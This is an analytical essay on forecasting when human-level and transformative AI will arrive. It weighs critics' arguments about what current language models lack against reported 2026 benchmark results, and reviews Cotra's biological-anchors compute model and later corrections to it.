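Engineers start with a large transformer with random weights and train it to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, as they did for the first reasoning models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that over the past year, training on artificial reinforcement tasks and carefully selected data has begun to take as much compute as general pretraining, or more. After training, developers freeze the weights, so the model doesn't change while people use it.

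Before it answers, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning, search for documents, and write and run programs. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it information, runs its tools and controls what it can remember. Memory matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context, at once.

| Part of the system | What people design | What the model learns |
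|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, training objective, choice of text | Grammar, facts, concepts, programming |
| Reinforcement | Practice tasks and the programs that grade them | Ways of solving problems and catching mistakes |
| Tools | Search engine, code interpreter | When to use them and what programs to write |
| Harness | Rules for storing and shortening the context | What to write in its notes |

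Most of what people design for AI systems isn't specific to one subject. The main exception is the practice tasks, which may hide a good deal of special sauce. To make a model better at finding bugs, for instance, a company has to invent bug-finding exercises and a way to grade them. Human knowledge enters through these tasks, as it did through the invented languages in McCoy and Griffiths's experiment.

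Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include much longer memory, continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skill while in use) and reliable decisions in interactive settings. They call these evolutions of the current paradigm because large teams are already working on them with the biggest models. They think AGI will need some of these evolutions. They consider the timing of a paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture or training method, nearly impossible to predict. So a forecaster can agree that something is missing and still expect developers to find it soon.

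### Results from 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a suitable outside force acts on it. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer checked the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

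AI systems have also taken on much larger software projects. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another run, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give users privileges they shouldn't have, and drafted patches for them.

METR measures AI progress in software by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizons of leading models double every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

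The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

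But multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This could make early progress look faster than it was, but leading models are now well past that range.

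These results count in favour of low requirements because nobody designed a separate architecture for number theory or operating systems. However, a computer can check a formal proof or test a program by running it, and developers can use these checks in training. Most of the critics' remaining arguments are about abilities that are harder to check.

### Chollet and unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Developers can give a system any one skill with enough practice, so he thinks only unfamiliar tasks reveal how intelligent it is. In the first two versions of the test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the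 player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning.

Late in 2025, the foundation behind the tests wrote that AGI would still require new ideas (ARC Prize, 2025). Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), described leading models' reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning they reasoned well only about subjects they already knew a lot about.

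In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the games, although people can solve all of them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether this gap was real or a "fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory. GPT-6 Astra closed the gap within eight weeks. The table combines ARC Prize's official results with scores Faisal reports for the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same software.

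| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 scored higher with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and shortens long conversations. Constantin (2026) concludes, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that the harness accounts for the higher score.

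That goes too far, because the software contains no knowledge of the games, and similar software did much less for the previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and shorten its context, but three times 7.8% is still only about 23%. GPT-6 also easily beat 7.8% with the standard harness. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the model, although it needed a good memory to perform at its best.

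The results weaken Chollet's case considerably. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying every possible action. But developers can train models on many similar games, and if they did, the test games would be more familiar to the model than they look.

ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of its test, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can create new ideas. The foundation has always said that its tests must change as AI improves. But each time models pass such a test, there is less reason to think that failing the next one will reveal a fundamental limit.

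### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks predicting words is the wrong foundation. He wants a system to have a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation, and to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. The model should predict an abstract description and leave out unpredictable details, such as how every leaf on a tree will move. V-JEPA, the video network that Garrido, LeCun and their colleagues tested on intuitive physics, works this way. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop the approach.

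One of his older arguments against language models is a calculation. If each new word has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n words is still correct is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 0.001 per step and n = 10,000 steps, the chance of success is about 1 in 22,000. But models can now notice mistakes and go back to correct them. If they repair a fraction r of their errors, the effective error rate falls to e(1 − r), and with r = 0.999 the chance of success rises to about 99%. Leading models regularly reach correct answers after very long chains of reasoning, so errors evidently don't accumulate as they do in the original formula.

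LeCun's argument about world models is harder to dismiss, but GPT-6's performance on the games partly answers it. ARC Prize found that the model reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules, invented its own shorthand to track what was happening, and used the rules to plan. So training on text and checkable tasks can produce a system that builds a world model when it needs one, without a special component for doing so.

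The games have discrete moves and simple graphics, whereas clothes, liquids and crowds are hard to describe in a short list of rules. A better test of LeCun's view would be to give a robot unfamiliar household jobs and compare how much practice it needs when a language model controls it and when a model trained mainly on video does. If transformative AI can be a research system that works through a computer, developers may not need to build robots that can handle such jobs first.

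### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton favors methods that rely on learning and huge amounts of computation, as large language models do, but he criticizes what these models learn. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what people would say instead of learning what happens when they act, as animals do. In his view, a model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world, so it has no way to tell whether its actions worked. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human text.

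Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly provides what he wants, because the model tries something and learns from the result. Developers are spending a growing share of compute on it. The game of Go is a precedent for taking this approach further, since human games gave AlphaGo a good start, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without them.

Human text makes this kind of learning much easier, though. An untrained model choosing at random among 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that search fails in nearly all realistic problems unless something narrows the possibilities. Pretraining on text narrows them for a huge range of problems at once.

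Proving Sutton fully right would require building an agent that never learns from human text and still becomes about as broadly capable as a language model. If he is right, the missing design might be simple and general, but today's leading models would be a poor guide to how close it is.

### Sutskever and generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes the best at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but developers train models like the first.

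Sutskever also argued that evolution may have given people good built-in biases for seeing and moving, because their ancestors did these things for hundreds of millions of years. Programming is too recent for evolution to have done the same, so if people still learn it from far fewer examples than a model needs, they probably have a better general way of learning. That would be special sauce in the strict sense, and practising more tasks wouldn't necessarily reveal what it is.

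The uneven abilities of models in mid-2026 seemed to support him. GPT-5.6 had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, but had trouble with simple puzzle games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. At least in this game, poor memory explained most of what had looked like poor generalisation.

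Smaller models provide better evidence for Sutskever's view. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Their skill at the puzzles carried over very little to the games. Leading models do well on both tests, which could mean either that generalisation improves with scale and better training or that their developers covered more kinds of task. Developers could find out by withholding a whole area of work, such as tax law, from training and measuring how much a model has to study before it matches a good human trainee.

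### Patel, Byrnes and learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the biggest thing missing is continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. They were reasonably good at tasks like tidying up transcripts, but they didn't improve with practice as his human editors did. A model often became useful partway through a session but lost what it had learned when the session ended.

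Patel thinks that giving a model better instructions doesn't solve this. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. No student would learn to play that way. He doubts that summaries of past sessions would work much better outside software engineering, because much of what people learn on the job is hard to put into words.

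The ARC-AGI-3 results support Patel on one point, that the model's notes left out a lot that mattered. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 scored 38.6% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.4% when the harness also preserved its reasoning. But the improvement came from a change to the software and didn't require a new way of learning.

Good notes can also help AI systems a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs while they play. They used an openly available language model and did no training on the test games, yet scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. However, a game's rules are much easier to write down than an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

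Steven Byrnes has a more demanding objection. People invented language, mathematics and industry without anyone to copy, and their brains kept changing as they learned. Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights could do something similar by keeping every new idea in its context. A context might hold what a person learns in a week or a month, but an entire new science would be much harder to fit.

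Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the gap may be one of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. An *AI 2027* co-author suggested a cruder solution, in which developers retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on what it has done at work.

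Greenblatt also doubts that AI has to learn as efficiently as people do. He estimates that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon. A run that size uses as much computation as over 3,000 lifetimes, so a system that learned as efficiently as the best people, and used no more computation per experience than they do, would quickly become vastly superhuman. Developers can probably get useful systems with much less efficient learning, especially since what one copy learns can be shared with all the others.

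Patel proposed testing whether an AI video editor understands a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would after six months. Byrnes's objection needs a longer test. Researchers could have a group of agents work for months, without changes to their weights, in a field that didn't exist when they were trained, and see whether progress stalls.

### Benson-Tilsen and new concepts

In the 2025 debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that language models mostly copy ideas instead of coming up with them as people do. He calls an idea originary if a person worked it out independently, even if others had it before. Children, for example, largely form their own concept of a chair and then attach the word to it, while language models get the concept and the word together from people who already had both. He thinks evolution found many algorithmic ideas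 for producing minds that can come up with ideas independently, and that humans have found few of them.

Abram Demski, the AI safety researcher on the other side of the debate, distinguishes several limits on what training can achieve. A model that only predicts human text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. If people also rate its answers, it can improve as far as they can tell good answers from bad. Training on problems that a program can grade removes that limit, but only for those kinds of problem unless the skill carries over to others. In principle, a model could then deduce everything that follows from existing knowledge, form new generalisations and reason from those as well.

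Demski admitted he often found models disappointing. He got good explanations of textbook mathematics from them, but basic mistakes when he asked about something slightly new. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the proof tended to assume the conclusion, and with newer models the mistake was just harder to spot. The 2026 proofs show that this weakness was temporary.

They also count against Benson-Tilsen by his own definition, under which any new idea is originary. He could still reply that a proof may combine existing concepts in a new way without inventing a concept like the derivative or natural selection. That distinction is reasonable but hard to test, because historians can describe almost any invention as a combination of earlier ideas. The fourth ARC-AGI test may help if its designers can find tasks that need a new concept and still have a clear standard of success.

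Another participant compared fixing missing abilities to playing whack-a-mole, since even if developers can fix every known weakness, there may be many others that nobody has identified. Demski replied that developers can keep trying after each failure, and that they may only need to fix enough weaknesses for AI to take over the research. His reply is a good answer to the claim that unknown problems make AGI impossible, but a forecast also depends on how many of these problems there are and how long each takes to fix.

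### Do tools make it a hybrid?

Marcus has long called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Leading models now write and run code, and in 2025 he said this had vindicated him. Supporters of scaling would say that the network is the important part and that a code interpreter is just a tool, like a calculator.

Part of their disagreement is about who supplies the rules. In AlphaGeometry, people wrote the rules of geometry into the symbolic part. A code interpreter can run any program but has no built-in rules for any subject, so the model has to write them itself. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a mid-year prize to "The Duck", a small language model that plays unfamiliar games by writing and running Python. People built the interface that lets the model treat each game as a programming problem, but the model has to work out how the game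 behaves.

Marcus is right that exact, symbolic computation is useful and that a neural network doesn't have to do everything in its own layers. Teney's experiments with small transformers also suggested this, because the standard design was poorly suited to exact procedures. But the need for symbolic computation adds almost nothing to the timeline, because programming languages existed decades before language models.

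Hand-designed symbolic reasoning can still help when computation is scarce. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without neural networks that looks for short rules to explain each grid puzzle. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The neural system that won the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, and a year later the two combined scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. But the best entry in the 2026 contest reached 91.25%, and Frieder's agents scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard by having a language model write the programs.

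Frieder attributes that performance to many complementary choices, including how the agents check each other's solutions and how the team compressed the model to fit on limited hardware. So design matters a great deal in getting the most from a modest model, but most of these choices are ordinary engineering, and the team didn't need a new theory of intelligence to make them.

### Does human text carry evolution's work?

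A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up some of what evolution built into their brains. Its success therefore doesn't show that a similar network could reach the same level from raw experience. If we counted GPT-3's training text as part of its design, a description of that design would be more than a thousand times as long as the human genome.

This is a strong objection to using language models as evidence about how brains learn, but a much weaker one to short timelines, because the text already exists. If people have unknowingly written some of evolution's special sauce into books and websites, engineers can use it without understanding it.

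Small networks can learn a lot without training on human writing. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer for an hour and a half on only the ARC-AGI puzzles, without their hidden answers. It got 44% on the first ARC-AGI test but only 7% on the second. By the end of 2026, according to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the second. These networks clearly learned something general about the puzzles. But people designed the puzzles around ideas that come naturally to humans, and Vakde notes that the training puzzles include every concept the test requires.

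AlphaZero and the networks trained on children's videos also learned without human writing, each in a fairly narrow area. So far, only systems trained on vast amounts of human text have become broadly capable. We would expect this if the text contains important special sauce, but also if it is the largest and most varied source of data available.

The objection matters most for subjects that people have written little about, where a model has less human writing to learn from and has to learn more from its own experience, as Sutton wants. Mathematics shows that a model can start with human knowledge and go beyond it when a computer can check its work. In areas without such a check, it's less clear what would take a model past the best human examples.

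### Failed predictions and remaining gaps

Critics have often mistaken a temporary weakness for one that would last until somebody found a fundamentally new design. Marblestone, Marcus and Dean cited poor results in language and reasoning in 2014, as did Zador in 2019. LeCun expected errors to accumulate in long answers, and ARC Prize thought that models could reason well only where they had plenty of knowledge. All of these descriptions were reasonable at the time.

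Most of the weaknesses that developers fixed in 2025 and 2026 were in tasks with clear measures of success. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also covers work that depends on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

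Designing a good test resembles running a research programme much more than proving a stated theorem does, so this is probably the most important gap anyone has measured. How bad the result is depends on how often METR's researchers would find a human colleague's design useful. Philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good, so the philosophy task is a less reliable measure.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to such work because a grader may not know for months whether a research direction was good. Developers might train models on expert ratings, or find that judgement improves as a side effect of other training. If neither works, they will need a new way to train models on slow and ambiguous results. One round of scores can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or hardly improving at all.

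## How forecasting models turn the requirement into a date

If compute can make up for missing design, a forecaster can get a date by estimating only how much compute would be enough and how quickly it is becoming available. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which jylin04 criticised in 2022. Cotra estimated how much training compute would produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when developers could afford it. Her target was a model that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30% a year.

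### From a brain to a training run

Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. An ordinary neural network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has connections. The compute needed to train it is

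C = F · H · K · P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of weights. The model has to learn from K · P^α examples. Measurements on existing networks suggested that K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many examples.

H is the effective horizon length, which the research institute Epoch AI explains as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. About a second of reading is enough when the model predicts the next word. If the model runs a company, it might take years to tell whether a decision was good, so each example requires far more compute.

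With a horizon of one year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

That is nearly 700 trillion times what GPT-3 took. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians are somewhat lower than this kind of calculation gives, especially for short horizons.

### Seconds or years

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her argument for a long horizon assumes that transformative AI must be about as data-efficient as people, and that researchers probably won't design such a good learning rule by hand soon, but would more likely get one through meta-learning. Evolution seems to have selected animals for the ability to learn, and each test of a slightly different brain took a generation, usually months or years.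 A developer who wants to know which of two networks is better at learning a trade might have to wait as long.

She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train a model on the steps. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for instance, played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty.

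Most jobs combine quick skills with slow ones, so the compute needed for training depends heavily on how much of the training has to be slow. In one of Cotra's sketches, a fraction q of the examples goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next-shortest horizon, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by more than 100,000. Nobody in 2020 had data that could settle the value of q.

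Later results favour the shorter horizons. Cotra estimated that, with a horizon of one hour, training a fairly small network to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. Leading models can now work out unfamiliar games, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so this kind of quick learning doesn't seem to need a horizon of years. But a puzzle game is much easier to learn than a profession, and the skills Cotra had in mind included doing the hardest parts of science.

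### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra combined six estimates, which she called anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. Her weight for each is the probability that it best describes the minimum compute needed. The last column shows how Kokotajlo interpreted the anchors in the discussion of his essay on flight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Special sauce, per Kokotajlo |
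|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Little |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | Some |
| Genome | One weight per byte of the genome, 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | A lot |
| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | A lot |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | A lot |
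| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | A lot |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used, or no amount | – | 10% | A lot |

The lifetime anchor is Cotra's version of the human-lifetime milestone. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total, only a few times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because existing networks needed far more experience than people and partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language. She then reduced the probability of very low requirements, reasoning that if 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

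The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only 750 million weights. Each weight would have to take part in over ten million operations a second, compared with at most about a thousand in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model within a few years. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess about how much of an ordinary network's training would have to involve long horizons. The anchor fits Zador's idea of a genomic bottleneck.

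For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The second figure assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm. She thought developers could probably succeed with much less compute, because natural populations are larger than an efficient search needs and survival is a noisy test of ability. If even this much compute is not enough, her model assumes transformative AI does not arrive this century.

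### What the anchors say about special sauce

Kokotajlo admired the report but thought its weights were lopsided. Cotra had put 5% on the view of Kokotajlo's character Shorty and 20% on the view that a little special sauce is missing, which somewhat more scale and searching can supply. She had put the other 75%, including her 10% for requirements beyond evolution, on views that a lot is missing. Kokotajlo knew of only one good argument for those views, the one about data efficiency, and it hadn't convinced him. His own weights included 50% for the short horizon, 20% for the medium and 10% for the long.

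The three horizon anchors translate only roughly into amounts of special sauce, because they all describe the same kind of network. Someone who favors the long horizon over the short one may think only that training will take ten million times as much compute, not that engineers must discover more. The anchors measure how much compute it takes to make up for a given amount of design. The possibility that transformative AI needs an idea no amount of compute can replace has to fit into the last 10%, which is much less than jylin04 would have given it.

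### The same anchor, ten years apart

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah put all the weight on the short horizon, and the median in his version of the model moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo did the same in his version and got 2031. Both had also changed some other settings, though neither thought the changes were large.

Two people who assumed the same anchor still got dates ten years apart, about as far as Shah's date had moved when he dropped every other anchor. Kokotajlo wondered whether the other settings mattered more than he had thought.

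They also disagreed about what a horizon is. Kokotajlo suggested that people have a horizon of about a second, since their brains update constantly. Shah replied that the horizon depends on the task, not on how often the learner updates. In his view, GPT-3 could handle tasks of up to 2,048 tokens, the length of its context, and had seen more than 100 million examples of that size. But they agreed that developers could do nearly all of a model's training on short-horizon text and then add a small number of long tasks, which would keep the average horizon short. Companies have since done something similar, although reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of compute than a small number of tasks would.

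Kokotajlo and Shah discussed the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, the setting that later turned out to matter most. Kokotajlo calculated that, at Cotra's assumed rate, nobody would match GPT-3 with a hundredth of its compute until about 2037. He offered Shah a bet at ten to one that somebody would do it by 2030, and Shah declined because he would have taken the same side. At those odds, that side is worth taking if the chance of success is above about 9%, so this was far from a confident prediction, but both took much faster progress seriously.

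### How growth changes the answer

To get from a requirement to a date, Cotra forecast how much developers would spend on their largest training run, how many FLOP a dollar would buy, and how much algorithms would improve. The product of these is the effective compute available each year. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her probability distribution over the requirement that lies below that year's effective compute.

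In Cotra's central settings, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years (listed in Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*). The result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

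If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

years = G / log₁₀ g

Suppose effective compute must grow by 12 orders of magnitude to meet the requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts annual growth at 3.6-fold in Cotra's forecast and 10.7-fold in reality. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude would take 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 years at the faster one. A requirement a thousand times larger would add 5.4 and 2.9 years, respectively.

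The next table applies the formula to Cotra's medians, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome | 10.0 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Medium horizon | 11.0 | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon | 14.5 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

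At the slower rate, the evolution anchor implies that transformative AI arrives 23 years later than the lifetime anchor does. At the faster rate, the difference is less than 13 years, even though the two requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion. Faster growth therefore makes the amount of special sauce matter less, as long as compute can replace the missing design. If it can't, G is infinite and faster growth doesn't help.

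The faster column also allows a rough test of the lifetime anchor. At that rate, effective compute would have passed the anchor's median around the end of 2024, and would pass the short-horizon median in late 2027. The world economy is not growing at 30% a year, so either the lifetime median was too low or the gains researchers measure on benchmarks don't fully carry over to transformative work. This doesn't rule out the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's distribution around it was several orders of magnitude wide.

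Neither rate can continue indefinitely. Cotra expected spending growth to slow, which is one reason her median was later than the slower column suggests. When growth slows, each remaining order of magnitude takes longer, so the size of the requirement again matters a great deal for anyone who thinks transformative AI won't arrive before the slowdown.

### Checking the forecast against five years of data

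Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. It divides research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, algorithms improve faster, and AI can do the remaining tasks sooner. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives Davidson's original result as 2040.

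In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander reports that the forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Cotra and Davidson made a small mistake in not allowing for longer training runs, and a large one in estimating algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when Epoch's estimate was 3-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

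Most of the change comes from that one number. In the formula above, replacing 1.3 with 3 and leaving everything else alone raises total growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, so a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 13.1 years instead of 21.6. Correcting all the other figures as well shortens this by only another year and a half.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image networks, but she chose a slower rate than theirs because she expected progress to be harder on a whole transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks the study misled her because matching AlexNet was an easy target, and measured progress is much faster on hard ones. Two years after Cotra, Hobbhahn raised the rate to between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold, which was in the right direction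 but still far below 3-fold. The 3-fold figure is itself uncertain, since other estimates vary widely.

Alexander concludes that the method mostly worked and that one bad estimate ruined the date. He adds that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the medium horizon barely moves the median. The choice matters little for Cotra's average, but someone who is sure of one anchor can get a very different date. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to close at the growth she expected.

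He also argues that the seconds-long horizon is ruled out because METR has found that models can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience the model needs during training to get useful feedback. A model trained mostly on next-word prediction may finish a task that takes a person a week. If so, METR's results are a reason to take short training horizons more seriously.

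### Was it a good method with one bad number?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, attacked the whole approach soon after the report came out. He didn't think anyone could use facts about brains to work out how much compute an unknown design would need, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. He also thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answered that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI.

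Alexander believes that no such new paradigm has appeared. He thinks reasoning models changed the trend, but not enough to break the framework. According to a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, reasoning models are exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, because developers had found a new way to use compute.

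On the scale of Cotra's forecast, though, the effect was fairly small. One estimate equated reasoning with about a tenfold increase in pretraining, which would be one of the 12 orders of magnitude. One commenter on the rebuttal put the benefit at about two years of progress at almost no cost, but thought it would not change the longer trend much because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. The rebuttal is more persuasive on the principle, because a forecast built on training compute had no term for this kind of advance and so could not have predicted a bigger one.

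The critic also objects to averaging the anchors. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But the errors don't cancel this way if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the question, and the critic thinks counting the computation inside nematodes is a clear sign of such a guess.

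That is a good reason to distrust the evolution anchor as an estimate of what AI needs. The anchor works better as a loose upper limit, which is closer to how Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the framework on his blog Cold Takes. He points out that some extreme amounts of compute will probably become affordable this century if the report's trends hold, whichever anchor is right. Removing the nematodes would change the median only slightly, because the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight.

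Both sides are judging the forecast too early, since AGI hasn't arrived. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but those forecasters have seen much of the same data. Crox's check shows that Cotra's method gives a much earlier date with better measurements of growth, but it can't show whether any of her requirements was right.

### Replacing the brain with measured trends

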